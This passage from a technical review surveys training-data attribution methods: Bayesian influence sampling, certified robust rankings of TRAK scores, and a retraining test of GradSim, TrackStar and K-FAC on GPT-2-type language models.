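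Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by taking noisy gradient steps while pulling the parameters back towards θ̂. At each draw, they record the losses on the training and test examples, which requires running the model but not storing the curvature of the loss.

They tested the Bayesian method on CIFAR-10 by retraining a network of about two million parameters on many random subsets of the data and measuring the correlation between predicted and actual test losses. The method performed about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation that represents each layer's curvature by two small matrices and corrects its eigenvalues. The Bayesian method did slightly better on the smaller datasets and slightly worse, within the margin of error, on the larger ones. Both beat plain gradient similarity and TRAK, which compresses gradients and corrects for their covariance.

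EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network. On the largest Pythia language model tested, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster at scoring 400 training sequences against 18 test prompts. EK-FAC requires a large initial computation that is worthwhile only over many queries. The Pythia comparison measured time and memory, because retraining would have taken too much compute, so the evidence for the Bayesian method's accuracy comes from the small network.

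The draws also give an influence for every pair of tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, "She" was strongly linked to the French "elle", and "3" to "three". Kreer and colleagues caution that γ and the sampling temperature are part of what the method measures. When they presented the work in 2026, they listed among its limitations that they don't fully understand how to choose these two values, and that its maximum scale was about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

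### Rankings that survive small changes in the data

A ranking of influential examples is less useful if slightly different training data would reorder it. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) puts an interval around each score to cover the values it could take on any dataset within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the original. This distance is the smallest average amount by which the data must move to turn one dataset into the other. If the intervals of two training examples don't overlap, their order stays the same for every dataset within the chosen distance.

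For neural networks, they apply this to TRAK scores of the form φ(z_test)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(z), where φ(z) is the gradient of the network's output and Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training data plus a small damping term. Inverting Q magnifies changes in directions where the training data vary little. In their example, the largest eigenvalue of Q was about 271,000 times the smallest. With ordinary distance between gradients, the intervals were so wide that not one pair of examples had a certified order. They then measured distance in units of the data's own spread in each direction,

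d(z, z′)² = (φ(z) − φ(z′))ᵀQ⁻¹(φ(z) − φ(z′)).

This lowered the worst-case sensitivity by a factor of 76, and the method certified the order of 68.7% of pairs.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because changing the distance also changes which datasets count as nearby. The new distance treats a shift in a direction with little variation as a large one, so it excludes many of the changes that made the old intervals wide. The intervals also come from a first-order expansion, so "certified" is a strong word for them. Most importantly, Li and colleagues trained only the 5,130 parameters in the last layer of a ResNet-18. That is a convex problem, so the result is weak evidence about whether rankings are stable when every layer is trained.

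The sensitivity of a training example's scores is proportional to the square root of φ(z)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(z), which has the same form as leverage. Li and colleagues used this quantity to look for label errors in CIFAR-10, after randomly corrupting 10% of the labels rather than using real annotation mistakes. The top 20% of examples contained 94.1% of the corrupted ones. In a separate check on a small MNIST network, removing the examples their method ranked highest raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random ones.

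### Removing the evidence and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence estimates against text they knew a model had learned from. They trained GPT-2-type language models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained each from scratch without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or set of facts. They kept the test questions that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model did not. The removed sentences were probably responsible for the full model's correct answers to these questions, so influence estimates for that model should identify them.

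Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The study ranked a sample of five million training sentences by how much more they supported the correct version, then counted how many of the top ten contained the grammatical pattern being tested.

They compared three methods. GradSim uses the similarity of gradients with no correction for curvature. TrackStar corrects for the covariance of compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates the curvature layer by layer, like EK-FAC but without its final correction. All three divide by the length of the gradients, so that a few outliers do not dominate. The table gives the results for the largest model:

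| Pattern | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | GradSim, share of top ten | TrackStar, share of top ten | K-FAC, share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need a negative ("not … anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
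| Question word order ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC was the best influence method on every pattern, which suggests that a good approximation to the curvature helps. Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest, but it did much better than TrackStar on question word order. BM25, a keyword search, found reflexives perfectly and matched K-FAC on question word order, but it did worse on the other two patterns. Someone looking for a known word may therefore not need influence functions.

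Facts were harder, with test questions drawn from 7,731 facts about pairs of entities, such as a country and its capital. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for one trained on Wikipedia. This left 52 usable facts for the first model and 261 for the second. At most 35% of the top ten sentences for the first model, and 26% for the second, mentioned both entities. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind and GradSim last.

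Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn which pronoun fits "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as a place and a date made up 22%, and most of these also mentioned a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to dividing by gradient length, which favours short texts.

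Removing a high-ranked sentence that lacks the target pattern may still change the model, so its ranking isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment didn't include removing the highest-ranked sentences, which would have tested this. William Dai and colleagues ran a similar test in concurrent work on 15 grammatical patterns. When they removed influential sentences that their grammatical filters had not matched, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

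The percentages may also understate performance because the filters were imperfect. In a sample that Sindlinger and colleagues checked by hand, the filter for question word order found only 62% of the relevant sentences, and 62% of the sentences it selected were correct. However, they trained only one model per setting, so they could not measure how much the results depend on the random seed.

Most users also don't have an incorrect sentence to compare with the correct one. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training text by its influence on the correct sentence alone, the results were similar for facts, quantifiers and question word order, but much worse for reflexives and words that need a negative. A developer investigating a single output would therefore benefit from writing a close alternative that the model should have found less likely and comparing the two influence scores.
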